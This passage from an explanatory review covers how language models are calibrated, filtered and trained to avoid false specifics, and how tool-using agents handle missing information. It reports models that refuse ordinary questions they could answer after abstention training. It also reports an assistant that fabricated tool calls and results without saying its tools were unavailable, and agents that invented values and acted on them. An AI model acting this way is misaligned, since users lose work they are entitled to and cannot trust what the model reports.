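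3. With n questions and a permitted error rate of α, use the threshold in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 questions and a permitted error rate of 20%, this is the 80th lowest threshold. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them all. So there is an 80% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case everything left in the answer is true.

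In theory, an answer can be made vaguer in any way, but Mohri and Hashimoto's program only deletes claims. It scores each claim by how many of five other sampled answers support it. Deleting about half the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share of entirely true biographies from 25–30% to about 80%. On real search queries, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of entirely true answers from 78% to 93%.

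Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make the answer vaguer. They sample 100 answers from a small Llama 3 model, start with the most common one, and add the answers closest to it in meaning, a few at a time. For each group, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers in the group but not the remaining ones. A calibration set determines how many of the 100 answers the final claim must cover.

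A language model was asked where the Yiddish singer Pepi Litman was born, and its first answer was "Kiev". The second version replaced this with a major cultural and historical centre "in central or eastern Ukraine", and the third shortened the location to Ukraine. Litman was born in Ternopil, in the west of the country, so the first two versions are false. The third is true if Ternopil counts as a major cultural and historical centre.

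On new questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, which suggests the answers were not much vaguer than necessary. Jiang and colleagues report that their small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. This comparison favors the small model, because their marking accepted vaguer answers, which GPT-4o had written. When they just told the small model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", which fits the poor results Goren and colleagues got from prompting.

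### What the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee holds only on average across questions. If most of the calibration questions are about famous people, answers about obscure people could be wrong far more than 20% of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set gives a poor threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 questions for each test and used half of them for calibration. Across 1,000 random splits, the share of true answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

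The most serious limitation is that new questions and answers must resemble those in the calibration set. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* on models given a relevant document. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 but applied the threshold to a different model, the share of entirely true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

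They also replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of true answers dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored that share, but many more answers were then empty, and empty answers count as true under the guarantee.

The guarantee can fail even for the same question if the circumstances change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model is given other models' opinions and conforms to them.

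Goren and colleagues' method for choosing a threshold limits the share of claims that are false, not the share of answers that contain a false claim. Across 500 runs on each dataset, the average error was close to the target. In their proof, they treat all claims as interchangeable, although claims from the same biography are likely to be right or wrong together. When they calibrated on LongFact and tested on biographies, the results were less favourable but still broadly followed the targets.

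Huang and colleagues don't claim a full guarantee, because they used the same data to choose their thresholds and to check the error rate. Their limit was also loose, since it allowed up to 10% of the remaining claims to be unsupported, and the unedited drafts already averaged only 7.7%.

### Confident errors and shared errors

None of these methods can correct a falsehood that gets a high score. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims were false. After editing with a threshold of 75, 38% of the claims were still false, and the text had lost about a third of its information.

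Some of the edits helped. Cukor was born in July 1899, and the method changed a wrong date in August to "the 1890s". But the text still gave his birthplace as Minnesota instead of New York and his year of death as 1993 instead of 1983, and it credited him with *Bringing Up Baby*, which Howard Hawks directed. Raising the threshold to 98 cut the share of false claims to 17%, but kept only 18% of the information and produced the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

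Goren and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the confidence score, and they compared several. Asking gpt-oss-120b to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.74 on biographies, compared with 0.69 for the best score based on token probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" did worse than chance, at 0.35. Rewriting still beat deletion by about 27% with the token-based score, so its advantage doesn't depend on stated confidence.

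Sampling has the same weakness, because a model can repeat a mistake. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a 76% chance of being the maker of the Volvo B58 bus. At that rate, five samples would all be "BMW" about a quarter of the time, and DRAG would return it as the answer. Taking more samples would make a different answer more likely to appear, but it would also make correct answers less specific.

A conformal threshold does account for confident errors, because they appear in the calibration set and raise the threshold. But if false claims often score 95, the program has to remove or blur most true claims that score less. Goren and colleagues therefore see their method as an addition to better-calibrated models and source checking, and recommend expert review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

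### Errors and costs that editing adds

The model can also introduce errors when it turns the selected claims back into prose. At the highest threshold, it writes in its biography of Cukor that a film "paired Katharine Hepburn with the role of Woman of the Year", which mistakes the title of a film she starred in for a role.

Such distortions appear to be rare. Goren and colleagues had three AI judges compare 500 rebuilt texts with the claims that went into them. The texts fully preserved 95.56% of the claims, left out 2.14% and distorted 0.19%. However, the judges only checked what happened to the selected claims, so they would have missed any claim the model added. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the finished text also depends on their assumption that rebuilding adds and removes nothing.

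Editing claims separately can also remove context that another claim needs. For instance, if the program removes the name of a film, a later sentence about "the film" may no longer make sense. Goren and colleagues found 114 such dependencies among 619 claims in ten biographies, but editing left only four claims unclear. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids separate edits by applying the calibrated threshold while the model generates its answer. The paper reports that this method produces more useful answers than deletion does, especially when claims depend on one another.

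The extra steps take time. Goren and colleagues measured how much time they added for biographies of ten people and compared this with giving the models more time to reason.

| Model and method | Average time | False claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, little reasoning | 9 seconds | 92% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning | 89 seconds | 80% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, little reasoning and editing | 80 seconds | 64% | 36% |
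| gpt-oss-120b, little reasoning | 109 seconds | 81% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, more reasoning | 231 seconds | 79% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, little reasoning and editing | 281 seconds | 64% | 76% |

The edited texts used a threshold of 80. Goren and colleagues argue that editing takes about as long as extra reasoning and removes more errors, but they processed the claims in parallel, so the times understate the total computation. Editing seems worthwhile for the larger model, but it removed nearly two-thirds of the information in the smaller model's answers.

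Scoring can take less computation when a reliable document is available. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well on biographies as asking a large model for its confidence. They estimate that the small model needs about 29 times less computation than a single pass of gpt-oss-20b. It can't help when a model answers from memory, because there is no document to compare the claim with.

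## Can a model be trained to be no more specific than its knowledge allows?

Editing methods must run again for every answer, but training can change the model so that its first draft already has the right level of detail. Most research on this kind of training has the simpler aim of teaching a model to say "I don't know".

### Training on example answers

Training a model on questions paired with their right answers can make it less truthful. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on four sets of factual questions without documents to consult. Wrong answers rose from 53% to 75%, and right answers fell from 32% to 25%. They suggest that many of the training answers were new to the model, so it learned to write things it didn't know. Ellinger and Groh cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024) for a similar point, that fine-tuning can help a model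 use facts it already has, while teaching it new ones may increase hallucination.

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, replaces the training answers that a model doesn't know. In the version Wei and colleagues tested, the model attempts each training question 256 times, and if every attempt is wrong, the training answer becomes "I don't know".

This cut Llama's wrong answers to 34%, but also cut its right answers to 20%. The model also began declining questions it could answer. After training on factual questions, it declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2%, down from 83%. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice science questions, where R-Tuning cut Llama's accuracy from 82% to 10%. The model seems to have learned to use a phrase without learning to check what it knows. The damage was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, which still got 53%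 of the science questions right.

### Rewarding three outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model is 30% confident that Alistair MacLean wrote *The Golden Gate*, naming him scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 points on average, so declining is better. Answering scores higher than declining only if the model is more than 50% confident.

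The training algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about *The Golden Gate* eight times, with two replies naming MacLean, four giving a wrong name and two reading "I don't know". The table shows the advantage of each reply under four schemes, two of which adjust TruthRL's reward.

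| Scheme | "Alistair MacLean" | A wrong name | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| TruthRL | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| TIAR | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.63 |
| KARL | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong name, so the model soon stops saying it. TruthRL encourages it slightly in this case. Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of questions, called CRAG, and tested them on that set and three others. These are Llama's average results without documents:

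| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right answers as examples | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model decline about equally often, but TruthRL kept far more of the right answers, so it must have taught the model something about which questions to decline. TruthRL's training also transferred to mathematics better than R-Tuning's. The TruthRL model declined only 3% of the school math problems and solved 85%.

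As expected, Llama declined more questions when the reward for "I don't know" was higher. With retrieved documents, it declined 15% of the CRAG questions at a reward of −0.5, 24% at 0 and 34% at 0.5.

### Changing the reward for declining

KARL bases the reward on whether the model seems to know the answer. If at least one reply in the group is right, both wrong answers and "I don't know" lose a point. If every reply is wrong, "I don't know" earns a point. This test of knowledge is generous, because a model that is right one time in five will produce at least one right answer in eight replies 83% of the time, and KARL will then train it to answer.

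KARL therefore produces more right answers than TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the source of its training questions, Llama got 43% right and 17% wrong with KARL, compared with 35% and 12% with TruthRL's reward. On biomedical questions, which neither version was trained on, it got 58% right and 10% wrong with KARL, compared with 39% and 4% with TruthRL's reward. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, KARL scores higher on both sets of questions, but it scores lower on Natural Questions if a wrong answer loses 3.

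*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage of "I don't know" for the difficulty of the question by adding 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that were right. In the example above, two of six attempts were right, so "I don't know" gains 0.33. The adjustment is positive when p is below 50% and negative when it is above, so it strengthens TruthRL's incentive without moving the point where declining becomes worthwhile.

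The gains were small. Llama did better with TIAR than with TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets, its accuracy was almost the same, and each result comes from a single training run. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues that does move the cut-off. The user states a risk level, t, and the model gets 2t − 1 points for declining, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining only if the guess's chance of being right is above t.

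In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for explaining why it can't answer. One of their questions asks for x² + y without defining y. The model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly says what is missing. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly explained the problem in 55% of all cases, up from under 1%. It also declined more of the unanswerable questions in two test sets it had not seen than it did before training.

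A similar reward could teach a model to say that a statute exists but it can't give the title. The current Abstain-R1 reward would instead encourage it to invent a title, because when a question has an answer, the reward deducts a point for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer. The question about New Zealand's breach statute has an answer, so inventing the "Data Security Act 2016" would score higher than admitting ignorance. The wording of many unanswerable questions also shows what is missing, so a model can learn to decline them without assessing its own knowledge.

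### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Three-outcome training sometimes produces a model that declines everything. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama on Natural Questions in batches of 64. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and "I don't know", and in those groups "I don't know" always earned the higher reward. The model soon gave no other reply. Every reply in a group then earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from.

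To avoid this, KARL begins with a stage in which half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, so that groups without a right answer have no effect. Using that reward for every question in the first stage also failed. The model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether and never started again, because training can only reward replies that the model sometimes gives.

Developers usually add a penalty that grows as a model's behaviour departs from that of the original model. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why this penalty may not prevent a collapse. Let p be the model's probability of answering instead of declining, and let v be the internal score that determines p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). On a single question, training changes v at this rate:

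rate of change = p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the average reward for answering, v₀ is the original model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the original model. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so once the model almost never answers, both are too weak to change it.

This would do little harm if each question had its own v, because the model would stop answering only the questions it tends to get wrong. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions, so if answering everything loses points on average, the hard questions can lower the probability that it answers the easy ones.

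Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mixture designed to meet that condition. They followed 500 questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to under 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover even partly.

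A developer could easily miss the collapse. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

GRPO adds another problem when the penalty for an error is more than 1 point. A penalty of 3 should make a model answer only when it is more than 75% confident. But suppose a group of eight responses contains seven refusals and one answer. Whatever the penalty, the answer's advantage is √7 (about 2.65) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. The cut-off therefore falls to 50%.

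Their repair is to make the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The reward has two parts:

reward = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model starts declining only after training, when its reported confidence falls below a threshold set by the developer. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right about *The Golden Gate*. Leaving out the αY term, its average reward is 0.79 if it reports 0.3 and 0.43 if it reports 0.9, so the honest report gets the higher reward.

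Without the αY term, the model could earn a full point by deliberately giving a wrong name and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues prove that when α is above 1, a higher chance of being right always raises the expected score, whatever confidence the model reports. They use α = 2.

With this reward, the small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model could learn to state it in words. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and free-form refusals may behave differently.

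TruthRL did not collapse, perhaps because it avoided the conditions most likely to cause a collapse. It uses a penalty of 1, which puts the cut-off at 50%. The untrained Llama also gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG with retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, the same untrained model got 39% right and 55% wrong.

### Training a model to choose its level of detail

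All these methods treat a reply as right, wrong or declined. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover partial answers. Ellinger and Groh train models to give them, using dates and places of birth and death for 1,640 prominent people. For each question, they build a target from the model's own replies:

1. The model answers 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
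2. A program finds the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers share. This may be a full date, a year or a century, or a city, a country or a continent.
3. The program rewrites some of the model's replies to state only that value. If at least 16 answers contain a usable date or place but no value is shared widely enough, the target is "I don't know".
4. The model trains on these targets, and afterwards needs only one attempt to answer a question.

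Each model therefore gets different targets. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had 1,318 targets that gave a full date and 105 that were "I don't know". LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, had 89 full dates and 748 "I don't know" targets. The targets depend only on whether a model's answers agree with each other, so they can be false. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898, and the trained model gives that year too.

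It is much harder to find what several answers share when the answers are names, so the researchers used a recognition test for other facts, drawn from GRANOLA-EQ. They gave the model a correct answer and 20 wrong ones of the same kind and level of detail. The model passed if it assigned the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one, for three wordings of the question. The researchers started with the vaguest correct answer, moved to more specific ones until the model failed, and used the last answer it passed as the target.

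These answers from the trained models, which Ellinger and Groh chose as illustrations, show what the method can do:

| Question | Before training | After training | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did David Lean die? (Gemma) | April 20, 1991 | April 1991 | April 16, 1991 |
| When was Judy Garland born? (Ministral) | June 10, 1922 | June 10, 1922 | June 10, 1922 |
| Who is the author of *Henriade*? (LFM) | Jean Racine | A French author | Voltaire |

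### Mixed results on dates and places

The next table shows the earlier information score for dates and places, multiplied by 100, so a refusal earns 0 and an error loses 100. "Prompt" means asking the untrained model to give only as much detail as it is confident about. DRAG merges 20 sampled answers into one. "Best fixed level" means cutting all the untrained model's answers back to the same level of detail, such as the year. The researchers chose that level after seeing which one scored best on the test.

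| Model and subject | Untrained | Prompt | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3B, dates | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 9B, dates | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 31B, dates | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| LFM 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3B, places | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
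| Qwen 9B, places | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 31B, places | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Training improved every score except Gemma's on places. The clearest gain was Ministral's on dates, where its score rose from −23.83 to 29.59, well ahead of every alternative. But training was barely better than using a fixed level of specificity for LFM on dates, and DRAG did better than training for Ministral on places. For Gemma, the largest model, cutting every date back to the year worked better than training, and a simple prompt worked better on places.

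The fixed levels also show how much correct information the untrained models' errors contained. Only 38% of Ministral's dates were right, but 75% were right when cut back to the year, so more than half of its wrong dates had the right year.

A control experiment on LFM suggests that the shared values matter, not just extra training or simpler wording. When the researchers trained the model on rewrites of its single answers, without looking for agreement, its score on dates fell slightly, from −73.5 to −75.6.

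### From dates to names

Dates and places can be given at different levels of detail. Anyone can shorten Einstein's birth date from March 14, 1879 to 1879 without knowing anything about Einstein. The names of authors, court cases and papers mostly can't be made less specific this way. Half of a docket number is useless, and replacing "Alistair MacLean" with "a Scottish novelist" requires knowing his nationality and profession.

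This made training examples scarce. The recognition test supplied only 69 to 85 targets per model, most of them at the vaguest level, compared with more than 3,000 for dates and places. Adding the recognition targets still raised LFM's accuracy on places from 37% to 48%, though they included no questions about places.

Ellinger and Groh tested whether the skill transfers by training on six kinds of question, such as who founded or performed something, and holding out four others for testing, about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. The scores below count a true but less specific answer as right. The last two columns show how often each version won a comparison of correctness and detail, excluding ties and pairs of wrong answers.

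| Model | Right before training | Right after training | Trained answer preferred | Untrained answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B | 7% | 38% | 46% | 4% |
| Ministral 3B | 12% | 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen 9B | 20% | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma 31B | 25% | 36% | 14% | 47% |

Gemma gave more right answers after training but still lost most of the comparisons. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where its untrained answer was better, it had declined to answer before training and gave a wrong answer afterward. "I don't know" made up only 2% of Gemma's training targets on dates and places, compared with 22% of LFM's, so training may have taught it to answer nearly every question. Ellinger and Groh suspect that their fixed requirement of 16 matching answers contributed, but they did not retrain the models with a different requirement.

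Higher accuracy could mean that the models had become vaguer about everything. To check, the researchers compared the questions on which each model had been least confident before this training with those on which it had been most confident. For every model and test set, training made answers coarser more often when confidence had been low. The odds of a coarser answer were 1.3 times as high on low-confidence questions as on high-confidence ones for LFM on SimpleQA, the weakest effect, and 11 times as high for Qwen on the held-out relations.

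So the models learned more than a vague style, but it is less clear what else they learned. They may use an internal signal of confidence, or follow a cruder rule, such as being vague about unfamiliar names. Some coarse answers may also be guesses, since the title *Henriade* already suggests a French author. Generic replies such as "an author" still beat every trained model more often than they lost.

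A stricter test would train one model on targets made from another model's answers. If that worked just as well, the model would be learning which questions are generally hard rather than how to draw on its own knowledge.

Ellinger and Groh suggest that, for names, a stronger model could merge a weaker model's sampled answers into a broader description, as DRAG does. A recognition test could then check whether the weaker model supports that description. This approach could turn several conflicting titles for New Zealand's breach statute into "a New Zealand privacy act", if the samples have that much in common.

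### Rewarding more detail

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the opposite concern, that models give vague answers when they know more. In the first stage of training, the target is "I don't know" for a wrong answer and a more specific answer from the dataset for a correct but coarse one. A model that says *The Golden Gate* is by a Scottish novelist is trained to say "Alistair MacLean", whether or not it had stored the name. If it hadn't, it is being taught a new fact, and it may learn to supply names it doesn't know.

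The reward in the second stage is more balanced. An answer at level j of the list, where level 1 is the most specific, earns 1/√j points. Declining earns 0 and an error loses 1 point. Suppose the model is 30% confident of MacLean, 95% confident of "a Scottish novelist" and 99% confident of "a novelist":

| Answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "Alistair MacLean" | 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| "A Scottish novelist" | 0.95 × 0.71 − 0.05 = 0.62 |
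| "A novelist" | 0.99 × 0.58 − 0.01 = 0.56 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |

This reward favours the most specific answer only when the model is confident enough, even though the method's purpose is to add detail.

After both stages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ rose from 61% to 75%, and its answers became more informative. The training also carried over to TriviaQA, another dataset of quiz questions. There, the model correctly answered 70% of the questions it attempted, up from 54%, but only 47% of all questions, down from 54%.

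Cohen and colleagues suspect that the trained models also learned to treat length as a sign of information. Of 200 mistakes the researchers examined, 13% were much longer than the original model's answers. The training data may have encouraged this, because two-thirds of the examples came from questions with several correct answers, where listing more of them counted as more informative.

### Training a model to express doubt faithfully

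A model can also learn to keep its specific answer and express the right amount of doubt about it. Ellinger and Groh cite Gabrielle Liu and colleagues (2026), who use reinforcement learning with "metacognitive feedback" to make a model's expressions of uncertainty match its confidence. Such training would need models to have useful internal signals about what they know, and Ellinger and Groh cite evidence from Park and colleagues (2026) that they do.

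This approach avoids the problem of ladders, because "probably" can qualify a docket number as well as a date. But a model could easily learn the word as a habit and put it in front of every answer about an obscure person, regardless of its confidence. If the word does reflect the model's confidence, repeated attempts at the same question should disagree more often when the model uses it than when it doesn't.

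Matching the model's confidence may still not be enough. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kumaran and colleagues that a model's reported confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct. The reward used by Che and colleagues scores reported confidence against whether the answer was right, as does a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues.

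A hedge also leaves the reader unsure which part of an answer is doubtful. Ellinger and Groh note that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. They suggest training models to adjust both how much detail they give and how much doubt they express, which would allow an answer such as "Einstein was born in 1879, probably in March."

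## When should a model with tools search, ask or leave a blank?

A model with a search tool could look up Einstein's birthday instead of hedging. But it has to notice that it lacks the date, copy the date correctly from what it finds, and report if the search finds nothing. Yona and colleagues argue that models with tools still need to be aware of their uncertainty. Without that awareness, a model will search too often or too rarely, and it can't sensibly weigh a retrieved page against its own memory.

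### Looking up a reference

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and one or two author names for each of 931 real papers. They asked the models for each paper's BibTeX entry, a structured record that researchers use to produce reference lists.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but got every field right in only 50.9% of entries. They rarely invented anything (1.8% of fields). Their most common mistake was to leave a field out (10.1%). An omitted page number leaves an unmarked blank, so a reader can't tell whether the model failed to find the number or the paper has none.

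| Field | Right for well-known papers | Right for recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 80% |
| Year | 99% | 67% |
| DOI | 90% | 52% |
| Page numbers | 93% | 41% |
| All fields | 93% | 65% |

The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so most of these errors happened despite a search. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, all but one of them well known. It got 85% of the fields right for those papers, compared with 92% for well-known papers overall, so skipping the search was not a reliable sign that it could give the correct details.

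Rao and Callison-Burch say that models often find the right paper but then rebuild its details from memory. This is an inference, because the search tools don't show where each field came from.

Separating the lookup from the writing gave better results. A program fetched each paper's record from bibliographic databases, and the model then revised its entry to match. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and of fully correct entries to 78.3%, and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude could call the lookup while searching, their entries improved less, and 4.8% of the previously correct fields became wrong. The comparison may favor the separate step, because it seems to have started from the benchmark's own link or DOI for each paper, while a model calling the lookup had to find one first.

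### When the search finds nothing

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that agents can't check every court citation, because some collections of legal opinions are not free to access.

A model may also reply without disclosing that a lookup failed. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for 3D printing in metal that gets its predictions from a separate program. In 725 runs with the tools cut off, none of the assistant's replies mentioned that the tools were unavailable. In 80.4% of runs it wrote a fake tool call, and in 17.5% it also made up the result, such as a "spatter index of 1.41". The developers added a filter that replaces such replies with a message that the values are unavailable, but the filter can miss invented values that don't look like tool output.

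Sometimes a simple instruction is enough to stop a model from inventing details. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%, although Llama then withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material covered. Goren and colleagues had much less success telling models to include only what they were confident about. It is probably easier for a model to check a claim against a page in the prompt than to judge its own memory.

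### Training a search agent to give up

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent to decline when it hasn't found enough evidence. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a reward for declining that depends on the question:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ − adjustment

Here p is how often an earlier version of the agent answered that question correctly, with a minimum of 5%. The exponent γ is a setting called "courage". Suppose the earlier agent was right 30% of the time, so answering earns 0.30 points on average. If γ is 1, declining earns 0.70, so declining is better. If γ is 0.2, declining earns 0.21, so answering is better. At that setting, answering earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above about 25%. The adjustment lowers the reward for declining when the agent declines more often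 than expected, and raises it when the agent declines less often.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned from example searches, and tested it on questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published figures.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% |
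| Fixed at 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% |

The fixed reward and AWA-RL left about the same number of errors, but AWA-RL kept more of the right answers. When the model had not seen example searches, a fixed reward of 0.05 made it decline 99.9% of questions, and AWA-RL avoided this collapse. However, γ = 0.2 was the best of several values on these same tests, and all the results come from one small model. Like most such rewards, AWA-RL gives no credit for a partial answer, such as a statute without its section number.

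### Values invented for a tool call

A program acts immediately on a value that a model invents, whereas a reader can question an invented name in a sentence. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When asked about defects at the bonding station, it looked up "BOND-1", but the station's code was S4. The database returned nothing, so the agent reported that there were no defects, even though the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

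The agent knew that the station existed but didn't know its code. In a test of 72 queries, Qwen3-32B invented 43% of such codes when it could enter any text, and none when it had to choose from a list of valid ones. A model choosing from a list can still pick the wrong code, but the code will exist.

An action based on an invented value can also be hard to undo. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds it permanently. An extra watchlist entry does little harm, but a similar guess in a payment or deletion could be serious.

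Several tests measure what models do when a request lacks a required value:

- Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, found that models from the Qwen and xLAM families asked for the missing value more than half the time but still often made one up. Training on pairs of good and bad responses raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the whole test from 49% to 70%, without making it worse at ordinary tool calls.
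- Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, gave nine open models 174 incomplete requests for medical and biological tools. The models handled at most 5.7% correctly and invented the value in up to 62.1%.
- *PSEBench* (2026) used 1,362 reports about patient safety with a fact missing. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models typically asked one question per case, while models specialized in medicine almost never asked. Llama 3.1 8B usually asked four or more, but rarely about the missing fact.
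- In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro did not know where an investor was resident for tax. It assumed the default in all 20 runs without mentioning it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had tools, looked up the missing fact without being told to.

Tzanis and Klontzas also built agents that can't invent a value. A program lists the possible values from the request and the tool's description, and a model only chooses among them. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. These agents handled 86–94% of the incomplete requests correctly. In a few cases, they filled the gap with another value taken from the request.

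The design of a form can cause fabrication. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with the number of replies but not their text, and asked what people thought of the post. The table shows how often the models invented an answer.

| Model | In prose | In a form with an "insufficient evidence" option | In a form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
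| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku avoided inventing anything in the last column by refusing to fill in the form, but a refusal would crash many programs. The option to report insufficient evidence solved the problem for GPT-5.5, but most of the open models ignored it. On a similar form about a customer's phone call with no transcript, GPT-5.5 always invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available". Forms with fixed lists therefore need an option for missing information, and developers need to check that their model uses it.

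Even a careful model can overlook missing information when its tools give no sign of it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a reservation when two people had the same name. When the search showed one reservation but reported two matches, 36 earlier agents cancelled in 54% of runs, while the newest Claude and GPT models always checked the second match and never cancelled. When the search showed one reservation and no sign of another, the newest models cancelled in at least 93% of runs.

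### Blanks that someone can fill later

A model needs actual values when it makes a tool call, but in a draft it can leave blanks for someone to fill in later. Journalists mark missing facts with "TK", for "to come", which is easy to search for because those letters rarely appear together in English. Programmers use "example.com" in sample code because the internet's naming authorities have reserved it and no real company can own it. A made-up customer number such as 12345 is less safe, because it may belong to a real customer.

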